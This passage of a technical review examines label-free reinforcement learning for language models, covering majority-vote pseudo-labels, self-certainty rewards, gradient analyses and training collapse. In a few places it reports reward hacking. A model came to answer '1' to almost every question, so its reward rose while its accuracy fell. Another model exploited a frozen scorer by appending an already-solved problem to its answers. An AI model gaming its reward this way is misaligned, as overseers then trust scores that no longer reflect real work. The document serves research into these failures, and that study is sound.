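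The probe predicted well which questions a model could answer, but was much worse at predicting which of several answers to the same question was right. On one set, its AUROC over all of Qwen3-14B's outputs was 0.91. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for a model from Mistral, no better than counting how often each answer occurred. Choosing the output with the highest probe score was therefore about as accurate as a majority vote, and far less accurate than always choosing a right answer when one was among the samples.

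Jang and colleagues got a similar result with P(True). Using it to choose among eight samples gave 89.7% accuracy on GSM8K and 34.5% on GPQA, almost the same as majority voting. So neither the probe nor self-evaluation was much better than a vote at finding the right answer among a model's own samples, and self-certainty alone was worse.

Agreement on an answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. Jang and colleagues used a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to check the Llama model's reasoning on GPQA. Outputs whose answers had many votes often contained faulty reasoning, even when the answer was right. Grading with an answer key wouldn't have caught these faults either, since it also checks only the final answer. The model's own assessment of its reasoning, measured with P(True), tracked the quality of that reasoning more closely than the vote did. But reasoning can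 be coherent and still be false. Olsson makes the same point about novels, which are usually untrue but may be more coherent than reality.

### Where the signal is weak

Confidence is least useful where a model knows little about the subject. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that Xi and colleagues used, Qwen3-14B was right only 6.6% of the time, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.66. The Mistral model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance, and the probe's was only 0.63. Xi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of 80 models by Tao and colleagues, which found that uncertainty estimates are less reliable for factual knowledge than for reasoning tasks such as mathematics. In that study, a model's rank for calibration was almost unrelated to its rank for how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

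A model learns its probabilities from text, so if most of the text on a subject repeats a popular misconception, the model may give the wrong answer with high probability. Its samples would then agree for the same reason that the copies of the newspaper do. On an obscure question, the samples may at least scatter and give some warning, but a common misconception can make them unanimous and wrong. Confident errors also occur without any widespread misconception. When asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990, Qwen3-14B answered York and put its confidence at 85%. The right answer is Glasgow. Even the probe, which Xi and colleagues had fitted to known answers, gave York a 66% chance of being right.

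A model can also start out favouring a wrong answer on most questions in a subject, even if it often produces the right one. If it gives the right answer in 30% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 50%, a vote over many samples will almost always choose the wrong one. A developer who moves from arithmetic to an unfamiliar subject may therefore find that voting, which helped before, now does harm, even with the same model and program.

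A developer can't tell from the votes alone which case applies. The model has to be checked against known answers, preferably in the subject where it will be used, because how closely confidence tracks truth varies with the model and the subject. When Xi and colleagues applied their trivia-trained probe to mathematics, it still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones, but its scores no longer worked as probabilities.

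## Does the training add anything the model did not already have?

Voting can raise a model's accuracy only to the share of questions on which its most common answer is right, but training on the votes can raise it further. When Zuo and colleagues used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of the model's 64-sample vote rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, and the average accuracy of a single output rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. If the training had only made the model give its original majority answers every time, both figures would have ended at 66.4%.

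Zuo and colleagues attribute the success partly to how a vote scores wrong outputs. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, the pseudo-label was right on only 37% of questions at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers varied so much that even when the pseudo-label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly earned 0.

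But this doesn't explain how a wrong majority vote becomes right. Suppose ten outputs include one right answer, two copies of a wrong answer and seven other wrong answers, all different. The vote rewards only the two matching outputs. That is the correct reward for seven of the ten outputs, but the update still makes the repeated wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely.

### Hidden knowledge

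Training a model only on its own outputs can't give it information it lacked. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept this but argue that a model may contain "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling seldom brings out. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, few people can quickly factor 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 and 97 multiply to give it.

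Similarly, computing the probability a model assigns to a given output is easy, but finding its most probable output can be intractable. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each complete output has a probability of 0.06. The other 40% of the time it starts with B and always continues the same way, so that output has a probability of 0.40. A program that picks the most probable token at each step will start with A and miss the most probable output.

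Huang, Block and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards outputs that it scores higher. When the score is the output's probability, a fully sharpened model always gives the starting model's most probable output. They drew 50 outputs per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often gave more right answers than taking the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning on outputs chosen this way also helped, so training can give a model some of the benefit of the search.

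But their definition doesn't require the most probable output to be correct. They also prove a limit on how cheaply sharpening can work. In the worst case, a method that only samples outputs and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{P(y^* \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*$ is the most probable output for question *x*. If that output typically has a probability of one in a million, *C* is about a million. Majority voting avoids much of this difficulty by pooling all the outputs that reach the same answer.

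### What voting does to one question

He and colleagues work out the effect of sharpening by majority vote. With a drift penalty of weight β, the best possible update multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is its reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With the majority-vote reward of 1 or 0, an ideal step changes the favoured answer's probability *p* to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

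Each step multiplies the odds of the favoured answer, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table starts from $p = 0.40$ and uses $\beta = 1$.

| Ideal steps taken | Favoured answer | All other answers | Other answers relative to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The figures are the same whether the favoured answer to 17 × 24 is 408 or 398. The probability of every output that reaches the favoured answer grows by the same factor, so the model keeps those solutions in the same proportions and merely stops producing outputs that reach other answers.

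This derivation measures drift from the current model, so the penalty resets at each step. If it measured drift from the starting model throughout, the ideal probability would stay at 0.64. A small penalty would still do little to limit drift, because with β at 0.005 the first ideal step would take the probability almost to 1.

He et al. turn this into a convergence theorem. They assume that the majority answer never changes during training and that its probability rises at every step. They conclude that this probability approaches 1, while the probability of all other answers shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step.

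A rise at every step doesn't guarantee that the probability approaches 1. The sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on keeps rising but stays below 0.5. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal one. With that assumption the probability approaches 1, although one inequality in the proof is reversed. The proof treats the rate of progress near *p* = 1 as the minimum, but progress is fastest there. Using the rate at the starting probability instead fixes the proof.

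The factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ holds only for ideal steps, and only in the limit. For the table it is 0.37, which the last column approaches from above. If each step covered half the distance, the factor would approach 0.68.

In practice, the favoured answer can start with a small lead and end up with almost all the samples. He et al. trained a model separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, drawing 1,024 samples at each step. The favoured answers started with between 7% and 15% of the samples, kept their lead throughout, and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

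Wang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on a trained model's error. The bound includes the share of questions whose most frequent answer is wrong, and training on more questions doesn't reduce that term. The model may still do better than the bound. The analysis also holds the voting model fixed, whereas TTRL takes a new vote after each update.

The theorem of He and colleagues considers each question separately, and its first assumption clearly failed in TTRL's run on MATH-500. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on at least 94 of the 500 questions.

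### Training on single problems

He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. Here the reward was the average log-probability of an output's tokens instead of a majority vote. They tracked whether the model was right when it took the most probable token at each step. Two problems went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer.

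On the two problems that the model began to answer correctly during training, the most confident of its eight sampled outputs was usually right even while its step-by-step choice was still wrong. The model seems to have already had knowledge that its step-by-step choice did not show.

In the next experiment, He and colleagues picked six problems on which the model's most confident output was mostly wrong and trained the model on each one separately, using the same reward. Its answers to two problems it hadn't trained on went from wrong to right, even though the training was reinforcing wrong answers.

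Those two test problems were the same two that had changed from wrong to right in the first experiment. The model's confident outputs on them were already mostly right, so a general shift towards confident outputs, learned on any problem, could have corrected them. The experiment therefore shows that sharpening can spread between questions, but two problems are too few to show how often it helps or does harm.

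A further run used majority votes as training labels for 32 problems, chosen because the model's most frequent answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of 64 samples. After 100 steps, none of these pseudo-labels was right, but accuracy had risen on two separate sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. He et al. suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally, which would explain why its other abilities survived but not why they improved.

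### The other questions in the batch

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue against such question-by-question accounts because each training update combines many questions. For every question, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that specifies how to change each parameter to increase the reward. It adds up the gradients for the whole batch and uses the sum to change the parameters, which all the questions share.

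In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for between 0.09% and 0.38% of the change in its output for two Qwen3 models. The share was 0.83% for a small Llama model with a batch of 64. In batches of eight, it was about 3% and 10% for the Qwen3 models and 30% for the Llama model.

A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little influence on its own question in a large batch. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions that the model sometimes answered correctly. By a first-order estimate, the combined majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Almost all of this improvement came from the other questions in the batch, which contributed about as much as they would have with correct labels.

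This would do no good if the errors on different questions added up. Wilson and colleagues therefore compare the majority-vote update with the one that ground-truth rewards would have produced from the same outputs:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,G_{\text{truth}} + E.$$

Here *s* is shrinkage, the part of the ground-truth update that is missing from the vote-based update. *E* is misdirection, the part of the vote-based update at right angles to the ground-truth update. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection changes what the model learns.

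Whether misdirection matters depends on how gradients add. The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If *B* gradients of length $\ell$ have an average pairwise cosine of ρ, the squared length of their sum is $B\ell^2(1+(B-1)\rho)$. If ρ is zero, the sum's length grows with the square root of *B*, like the typical distance from the start after *B* steps in random directions. If ρ is positive, the part the gradients share eventually dominates and the length grows in proportion to *B*.

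Suppose a share *w* of the questions have wrong labels, and the typical error is *k* times as long as the typical ground-truth gradient. The length of the misdirection relative to the ground-truth update, *M*, then satisfies

$$M^2 = w\,k^2\,\frac{1+(wB-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g},$$

where $\rho_e$ is the average cosine between errors and $\rho_g$ the average cosine between ground-truth gradients. Take an invented case in which half the labels are wrong, *k* is 1 and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, so that $\rho_e$ is zero, misdirection is 29% of the ground-truth update in a batch of 256 and 10% in a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as aligned as the ground-truth gradients, it is 54% in a batch of 256 and stays above 50% however large the batch.

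Errors are coherent when they push training in the same direction across different questions. In Qwen3-4B-Base, ground-truth gradients had an average cosine of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The majority-vote errors had cosines of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about what a random reward produces.

### Measuring the direction

Two ground-truth updates computed from different questions don't match perfectly either, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. Wilson and colleagues split the questions into halves and corrected for this noise with

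$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}.$$

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine between the majority-vote update on one half and the ground-truth update on the other was 0.834. The cosine between the updates on the two halves was 0.842 when both used ground truth and 0.831 when both used votes, which gives a corrected cosine of about 1. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the corrected estimates before training lay between 0.997 and 1.013, and none differed detectably from 1. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

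These comparisons leave out questions whose sampled outputs were all right or all wrong, because ground-truth rewards give no update there. A vote may still reinforce a wrong answer when all the outputs are wrong. When Wilson and colleagues included both kinds of question for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was 0.985, still not detectably below 1, but misdirection within the batch rose from 43% to 75% of the ground-truth update.

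They then compared different kinds of error on the same outputs from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The length rule in the table flips the rewards of the longest correct outputs and the shortest incorrect ones.

| Reward | Outputs with the wrong reward | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Ground truth, 20% flipped by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Ground truth, 30% flipped by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
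| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Match with one randomly chosen output | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Self-certainty, controlled for length | not applicable | 0.969 |

Random flips shorten the expected update but don't change its direction. If 20% of rewards flip, a right output earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. The difference is 0.6 instead of 1, so the expected update is 60% as long. The length rule makes similar errors on every question, and at a 30% error rate the update points slightly away from the ground-truth direction.

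Self-certainty falls short because it rewards confident outputs on every question, even those where confidence is misleading. The result also depends on the model. After the same control for length, self-certainty's corrected cosine was 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models but only 0.76 and 0.79 on two Llama models.

However, the size and frequency of errors matter as well as their coherence. The errors of length-controlled self-certainty were about as aligned with each other as those of the 20% length rule, yet the corrected cosine was 0.969 for self-certainty and 0.287 for the length rule. The formula for misdirection includes all three factors, so it allows for such a gap.

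Majority-vote errors can also become coherent during training. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, note that a model could earn the full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an almost identical case in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, one of the five models whose errors Wilson and colleagues found to be incoherent before training. The model came to answer "1" to nearly every question. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1.

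### What the votes taught

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics questions, once with majority-vote rewards and once with ground-truth rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, which barely overlaps with the training set. Before training, the majority answer among 64 samples was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%). The rate of change from wrong to right was 7.3% between two sets of samples from the same trained model. Only three of the other 68 problems went from right to wrong after training.

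The model hadn't trained on these problems, so reinforcing its original answers to them can't explain why wrong answers became right. It had probably learned something from the training questions that also applied to the test. Even so, a minority of its samples may already have been right before training. After ten steps of either kind of training, at least one of 64 samples was right on about 86% of the hardest problems.

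Some of what carries over may be basic habits such as finishing a solution and stating the answer in the required format. The training program gives no reward to an output without a readable answer, so even label-free training includes a small outside check. About 67% of Qwen3-4B-Base's outputs had a readable answer at the first step, and 87% did at step 10 of one majority-vote run.

TTRL's results also hint that much of the improvement from training may come from getting the model to use abilities it already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right and 36.3% of the medium ones, so difficulty wasn't its main obstacle. After training on the easiest problems, it got 71.2% of them right, and its average output shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

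Across all of MATH-500, most of the gain for Qwen3-4B-Base was what sharpening predicts. Majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single output by 23.7 points, but the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% (2.6 points before rounding). Ground-truth training raised single-output accuracy by 26.2 points and vote accuracy to 84.5%. The two rewards therefore improved the model's ability to commit to an answer by nearly the same amount, but ground-truth training did much more to correct the majority answers.

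The difference in the final votes is hard to explain by updates pointing the wrong way within each batch. At step 20, the majority-vote update still contained 98% of the ground-truth update and pointed only 14 degrees away from it. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, which is small but clearly above the 0.001 for a random reward, so the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would. Two training runs can end in different places even when their updates are nearly identical at each step.

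Taking a new vote at each step also mattered. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues took pseudo-labels from the frozen starting model instead of the current one. These labels were almost as accurate (33% correct, against 35%), but the resulting update contained only 63% of the ground-truth update.

All their training runs used the same model and lasted at most 26 steps, so they provide little evidence about longer runs, in which majority-vote training often collapses. Qwen models can also improve under rewards unrelated to correctness, so a gain on a Qwen model isn't proof that the votes supplied useful information. The cosines compare raw gradients, whereas the optimiser used in training rescales them for each parameter.

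### An experiment to separate the two accounts

On both accounts, a model trained on a single question will settle on its majority answer, right or wrong. Both allow that training on one question can improve the answer to another, and neither treats the votes as outside information about correctness. They differ over what happens when a question with a wrong majority shares a batch with hundreds of others. On the question-by-question account, the question's own pseudo-label should reinforce the wrong answer. According to Wilson and colleagues, that label should hardly matter, and training on the other questions may correct the answer.

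TTRL's gain on MATH-500 favours the second view, because the model trained on the same questions whose majority answers it corrected. But the gain doesn't show whether the wrong labels on those questions slowed the correction.

To test this, a developer could find 200 questions with known answers on which a clear majority of a model's answers agree on the same wrong one, and mix them with several thousand other questions. One copy of the model would train on majority votes for all the questions. A second copy would see the same batches but get no reward on the 200. If the majority-vote labels on those 200 questions affect how the model learns to answer them, the second copy should end up with the right majority answer on more of them. If Wilson and colleagues are correct, the two copies should do about equally well.

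The developer could then repeat the experiment with 200 questions on which the model makes the same mistake, such as misusing one formula. The share of wrong labels would be unchanged, but the errors would now be coherent. Wilson and colleagues' account implies that the first copy should then do worse, while the theorem about single questions gives no reason to expect a difference. The test should also vary the number of passes through the data, because a wrong label that persists pushes the model in the same direction on each pass, and a share of less than 1% per update may add up.

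## When does the training improve reasoning, and when does it collapse?

In short runs on mathematics, label-free training has worked almost as well as training with an answer key. Zhao and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on the same 7,500 problems from MATH. They rewarded one copy for self-certainty (the Intuitor method), one for agreeing with the majority vote and one for matching the known answers. Training took 58 steps, about one pass through the problems. They tested the copies on MATH-500, GSM8K and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

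| Training reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% |
| Known answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |

On the two mathematics tests, training with self-certainty produced about three quarters of the gain from training with known answers, and training with majority vote produced nearly all of it. Only self-certainty raised the LiveCodeBench score.

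Intuitor also worked on several other models. It raised Qwen2.5-7B from 63.6% to 75.0% on MATH-500, the same score as training with known answers. OLMo 2, whose training data is public, went from 30.2% to 37.2% on MATH problems, against 37.4% with known answers. But Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at the very start of training with the original settings, so Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more outputs per problem. A Llama model that had only been pretrained stayed near zero accuracy.

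Other groups also reported early gains. Prabhudesai and colleagues used an entropy reward in their method, RENT. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues used majority votes in theirs, SRT (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025).

### What the early gains consist of

Much of the early improvement comes from presenting answers properly. The smallest model that Zhao and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B, started at 0.2% on GSM8K because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. After training with Intuitor, it scored 71.1%. It could probably already do most of the sums and learned to respond to the prompt, since one pass through 7,500 problems without answers is unlikely to have taught it arithmetic.

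Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in *No Free Lunch*. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems with self-certainty, and sorted its answers to MATH-500 by whether they were right and whether they followed the required format.

| Training steps | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | Wrong | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 205 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 206 | 289 |
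| 40 | 261 | 0 | 235 | 261 |

In the first 20 steps, the model gained 28 answers that counted as correct, but the total number of right answers fell by two. The whole gain came from formatting. In the next 20 steps it lost 28 right answers. (Zhang and colleagues give 235 as the number of right answers at step 40, but in their own breakdown that is the number of wrong ones.)

The results of Zhao and colleagues fit this account. After ten steps of Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.8% on MATH-500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly higher than after all 58 steps. Its programming score, however, rose later in the run.

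Training can also help a model finish its answer within the token limit. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by $x^2 - 1$. Before training, the model reached the right answer, $-13x + 3$, after about 2,800 tokens. It then generated text about whether to write this as $3 - 13x$ instead, and reached the 3,072-token limit before giving a final answer. After 40 steps with an entropy reward, it gave the right answer in a short solution. Over those 40 steps, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 58.7% to 74.8%.

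Some of that rise may depend on the tight token limit. Qwen3-4B, trained with the same reward, improved from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH-500 after 80 steps. On AIME 2025, with a looser limit of 20,480 tokens, its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 30.8%. The size of the fall is uncertain because AIME has few problems, but shorter working could explain the difference, since it would help most when the limit is tight.

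The gain on LiveCodeBench is also hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues track the Intuitor model's responses to one programming problem during training. For the first 20 steps, the model only copied the placeholder "YOUR CODE HERE" from the prompt. At step 30 it wrote a plan and a faulty program, and at step 40 it solved the problem. The model trained on known answers returned only the placeholder on another problem, so part of the difference in scores may come from how often the models attempted the task. The gain also depended on the drift penalty. Intuitor scored 15.3% with a penalty weight of 0.005 but only 8.1% with no penalty, which is below the starting model's score.

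The reward may not need to carry much information about correctness if a model mainly needs to learn how to respond. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models improve even with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, sometimes as much as with rewards based on known answers. Other model families often didn't show the same gains. So, at least for Qwen models, improvement over the starting model is weak evidence that a confidence reward works.

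Zhao and colleagues tested a random reward on Qwen2.5-3B, giving each output 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it badly damaged the model. So not every reward would have produced Intuitor's gain in their setting. A stricter comparison would reward every output that states a final answer in the required format, right or wrong, because formatting seems to account for much of the early gain.

### What happens when training continues

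Zhang and colleagues continued training with self-certainty for 80 steps. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, the version its developers tuned to follow instructions, and a smaller Qwen model pretrained on much more mathematics.

| Training steps | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
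| 60 | 49.6% | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 49.6% | 67.0% |

The instruction-tuned model got worse from the start, probably because it already formatted its answers well and had little to gain. The math model was still improving when the training run ended.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "if", which often introduce a check or a change of approach. Models are usually uncertain about what comes next at these points, so rewarding confidence discourages such words. Their frequency in Qwen2.5-3B's answers fell by more than half in 40 steps. The polynomial problem shows how this could lead to wrong answers. After 80 steps with the entropy reward, Qwen3-1.7B set it up correctly but miscalculated 5 + 7 − 12 − 8 − 5 as −5 instead of −13, and answered $-5x + 3$ without checking.

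He et al. ran longer experiments with five rewards, tuning the settings for each separately. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, 64 per step. Early on, training with majority vote as the reward matched or beat training with known answers on three sets of competition problems. Then the model's samples agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell.

The rewards failed in different ways. With self-certainty and majority vote, performance declined slowly and didn't collapse within one pass, which took about 270 steps. Rewarding the raw probability of an output made answers very short. Rewards based on token-level entropy and length-averaged log-probability led to repetition, because once a sentence has appeared several times, the next copy is easy to predict and raises the average score per token.

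Most changes to the settings only hastened or delayed the collapse. With majority vote, the model stayed stable for the full pass with eight or fewer samples per question, but collapsed within 220 steps with 16 samples and within 180 with 32. A larger vote gives a better estimate of the model's most likely answer, but He et al. think it also strengthens the push towards the majority, which would explain the faster collapse. A drift penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When they combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes.

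### Small training sets

The number of different problems mattered more. He and colleagues trained the same model with majority vote on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. The model stayed stable on sets of 32 and 128 problems, but its accuracy declined on sets of 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

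The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest, so too much practice on each problem can't explain this pattern. He et al. suggest that a model can fit a few problems by making small, local changes. Their finding that the model drifted about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32 supports this.

Another possible reason is how the reward works. A majority-vote reward doesn't change the model when all the samples for a question agree. With 32 problems, the model soon reached near-total agreement, and the updates must then have become very small. With thousands of problems, the samples keep disagreeing on some, so the updates continue. The model then gets more reward from a habit that produces agreement on every question, such as always giving the same number, than from learning the answers one at a time.

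This makes label-free training safer when a developer only needs answers to a fixed set of questions. The developer can train a copy of the model on those questions, collect its answers and then discard the copy. When He and colleagues tried this test-time training on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition, accuracy rose and then levelled off, both on those problems and on a separate competition. When they trained on the 17,000 problems, accuracy rose and then fell, as usual.

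A stable model can still be wrong, however. The model also stayed stable when it trained on 32 problems with wrong majority answers, but its majority answers to all 32 were still wrong, and almost all its samples agreed with them.

The boundary between 128 and 512 problems probably depends on the model. He and colleagues tested only one model at these sizes. Zuo and colleagues obtained large gains by training on the 500 problems of MATH-500, using a model with more mathematical pretraining.

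### Which models last longest

When He and colleagues trained different models with majority vote, they tracked how often the vote gave an output the same reward as the answer key would have. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this figure fell almost to zero by step 200. For a model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked reasoning, it stayed above 80% throughout. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version of it collapsed later. Larger models didn't last longer. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and an eight-billion-parameter model from another family collapsed about 40 steps before its three-billion-parameter counterpart.

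Zhang and colleagues think the key factor is the model's entropy before training. They averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained the mixtures with self-certainty. Mixtures close to the base model had high entropy and improved, while those with 20% or more of the instruction-tuned model hardly improved. Runs by He and colleagues showed the opposite relation, as the base models had higher entropy and collapsed sooner. The two results are compatible if entropy mainly indicates how much untidy output training can clean up. A model with high entropy could then gain more at first without taking longer to collapse.

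Across seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, He and colleagues found that those that took longer to collapse when trained on majority vote also gained more from ordinary training with known answers. They define the model collapse step as the point at which fewer than 1% of the vote-based rewards match the answer key, which happens when the samples agree on a wrong answer to almost every question. A likely reason for the correlation is that both kinds of training need a model that already produces right answers fairly often.

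With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models failed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The test generated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with known answers, so it could save a developer money when choosing a model to train. But the seven results fall into two widely separated groups, so it is hard to know how well the test ranks similar models. He and colleagues also describe the test as needing no known answers, although their definition compares each reward with the answer key. A developer without an answer key could watch for the samples to become unanimous, but this would also happen if the model had learned the right answers.

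### Faithful reasoning before training

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models on sets of 1,024 problems in subjects including mathematics and science. Majority vote helped only the mathematical Qwen models. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps, converging on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. These failures occurred even though the models had some help from an answer key, which Rahman and colleagues had used to remove problems that a model always or never solved in 16 attempts.

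Wrong labels alone don't seem to explain these failures. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some answers in the training answer key with the model's most frequent wrong answer to the question. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when 70% of the answers were wrong. But those wrong answers didn't change during training, and the other 30% of the answers were right. With majority vote, a model can earn the full reward on every question by making its samples agree, even if they agree on a wrong answer.

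To find out why some models failed, Rahman and colleagues first looked at how varied the models' outputs were. The Llama models failed more often than the Qwen models, but their outputs were more varied. The two differed more clearly in faithfulness, meaning whether the working supports the final answer. Rahman and colleagues assessed this with another language model. In mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers came after working that didn't justify them.

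Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with known answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its highest reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps but gained 29.7 points. They conclude that Llama had memorised the eight answers, whereas Qwen had learned methods it could use on other problems.

Faithfulness should matter at least as much when there are no labels. If the reasoning in each sample leads to its answer, two samples that agree have probably both solved the problem or both made the same mistake. Samples whose reasoning has little to do with the answer may agree only because the model tends to guess that answer, and rewarding agreement strengthens this tendency.

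Rahman and colleagues then tried to make Llama-3.2-3B more suitable for this kind of training. They trained one copy on an extra 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They fine-tuned versions of both on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning or only the finished solution. In the majority-vote training that followed, only the versions that had learned from full reasoning improved substantially, and the one with the extra mathematical text improved most. Llama's standard instruction-tuned version either did not improve or got worse.

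This is good evidence that prior training can prevent failure, but weaker evidence that faithfulness is the reason. Fine-tuning on full reasoning made the models' working more faithful, but it also involved almost four times as much text and taught them to write longer solutions. Rahman and colleagues also kept only reasoning that reached the right answer, so the models had learned from known answers before the label-free stage began.

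### Programming

Majority vote doesn't suit programming, so Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested four certainty-based rewards, including self-certainty and token-level entropy. They used 6,753 programming problems to train the DeepSeek model that had lasted so well in He and colleagues' experiments. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward for passing test cases.

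The certainty-based rewards again did well early on. With token-level entropy, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% at step 30, above the 15.4% that the copy trained with test cases reached at step 100. After that, accuracy levelled off or declined with all four rewards. With self-certainty, it had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

As this happened, the average answer shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, depending on the reward. With test cases as the reward, the average was still about 5,300. The models trained on certainty also repeated themselves more and used fewer of the words that mark reasoning. All four rewards are averages per token, so being short doesn't in itself raise an answer's score, but leaving out exploratory passages does, because the next token in them is hard to predict.

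The same starting model remained stable when trained on mathematics with majority vote, but collapsed when trained on code with certainty rewards. The difference may be due to the subject, the reward, or the number of samples. Jin and colleagues drew 16 outputs per problem, twice as many as He and colleagues, and they too found that the number of samples affects how quickly a model collapses.

### Frozen and moving scorers

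Zhao and colleagues were more optimistic about self-certainty because of an experiment that compared two scorers. When a frozen copy of the starting model scored the outputs, the model being trained learned after about 100 steps to exploit the scorer by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Outputs suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. When the model scored its own outputs as it changed, training stayed stable. They concluded that a scorer that changes with the model prevents this kind of exploitation.

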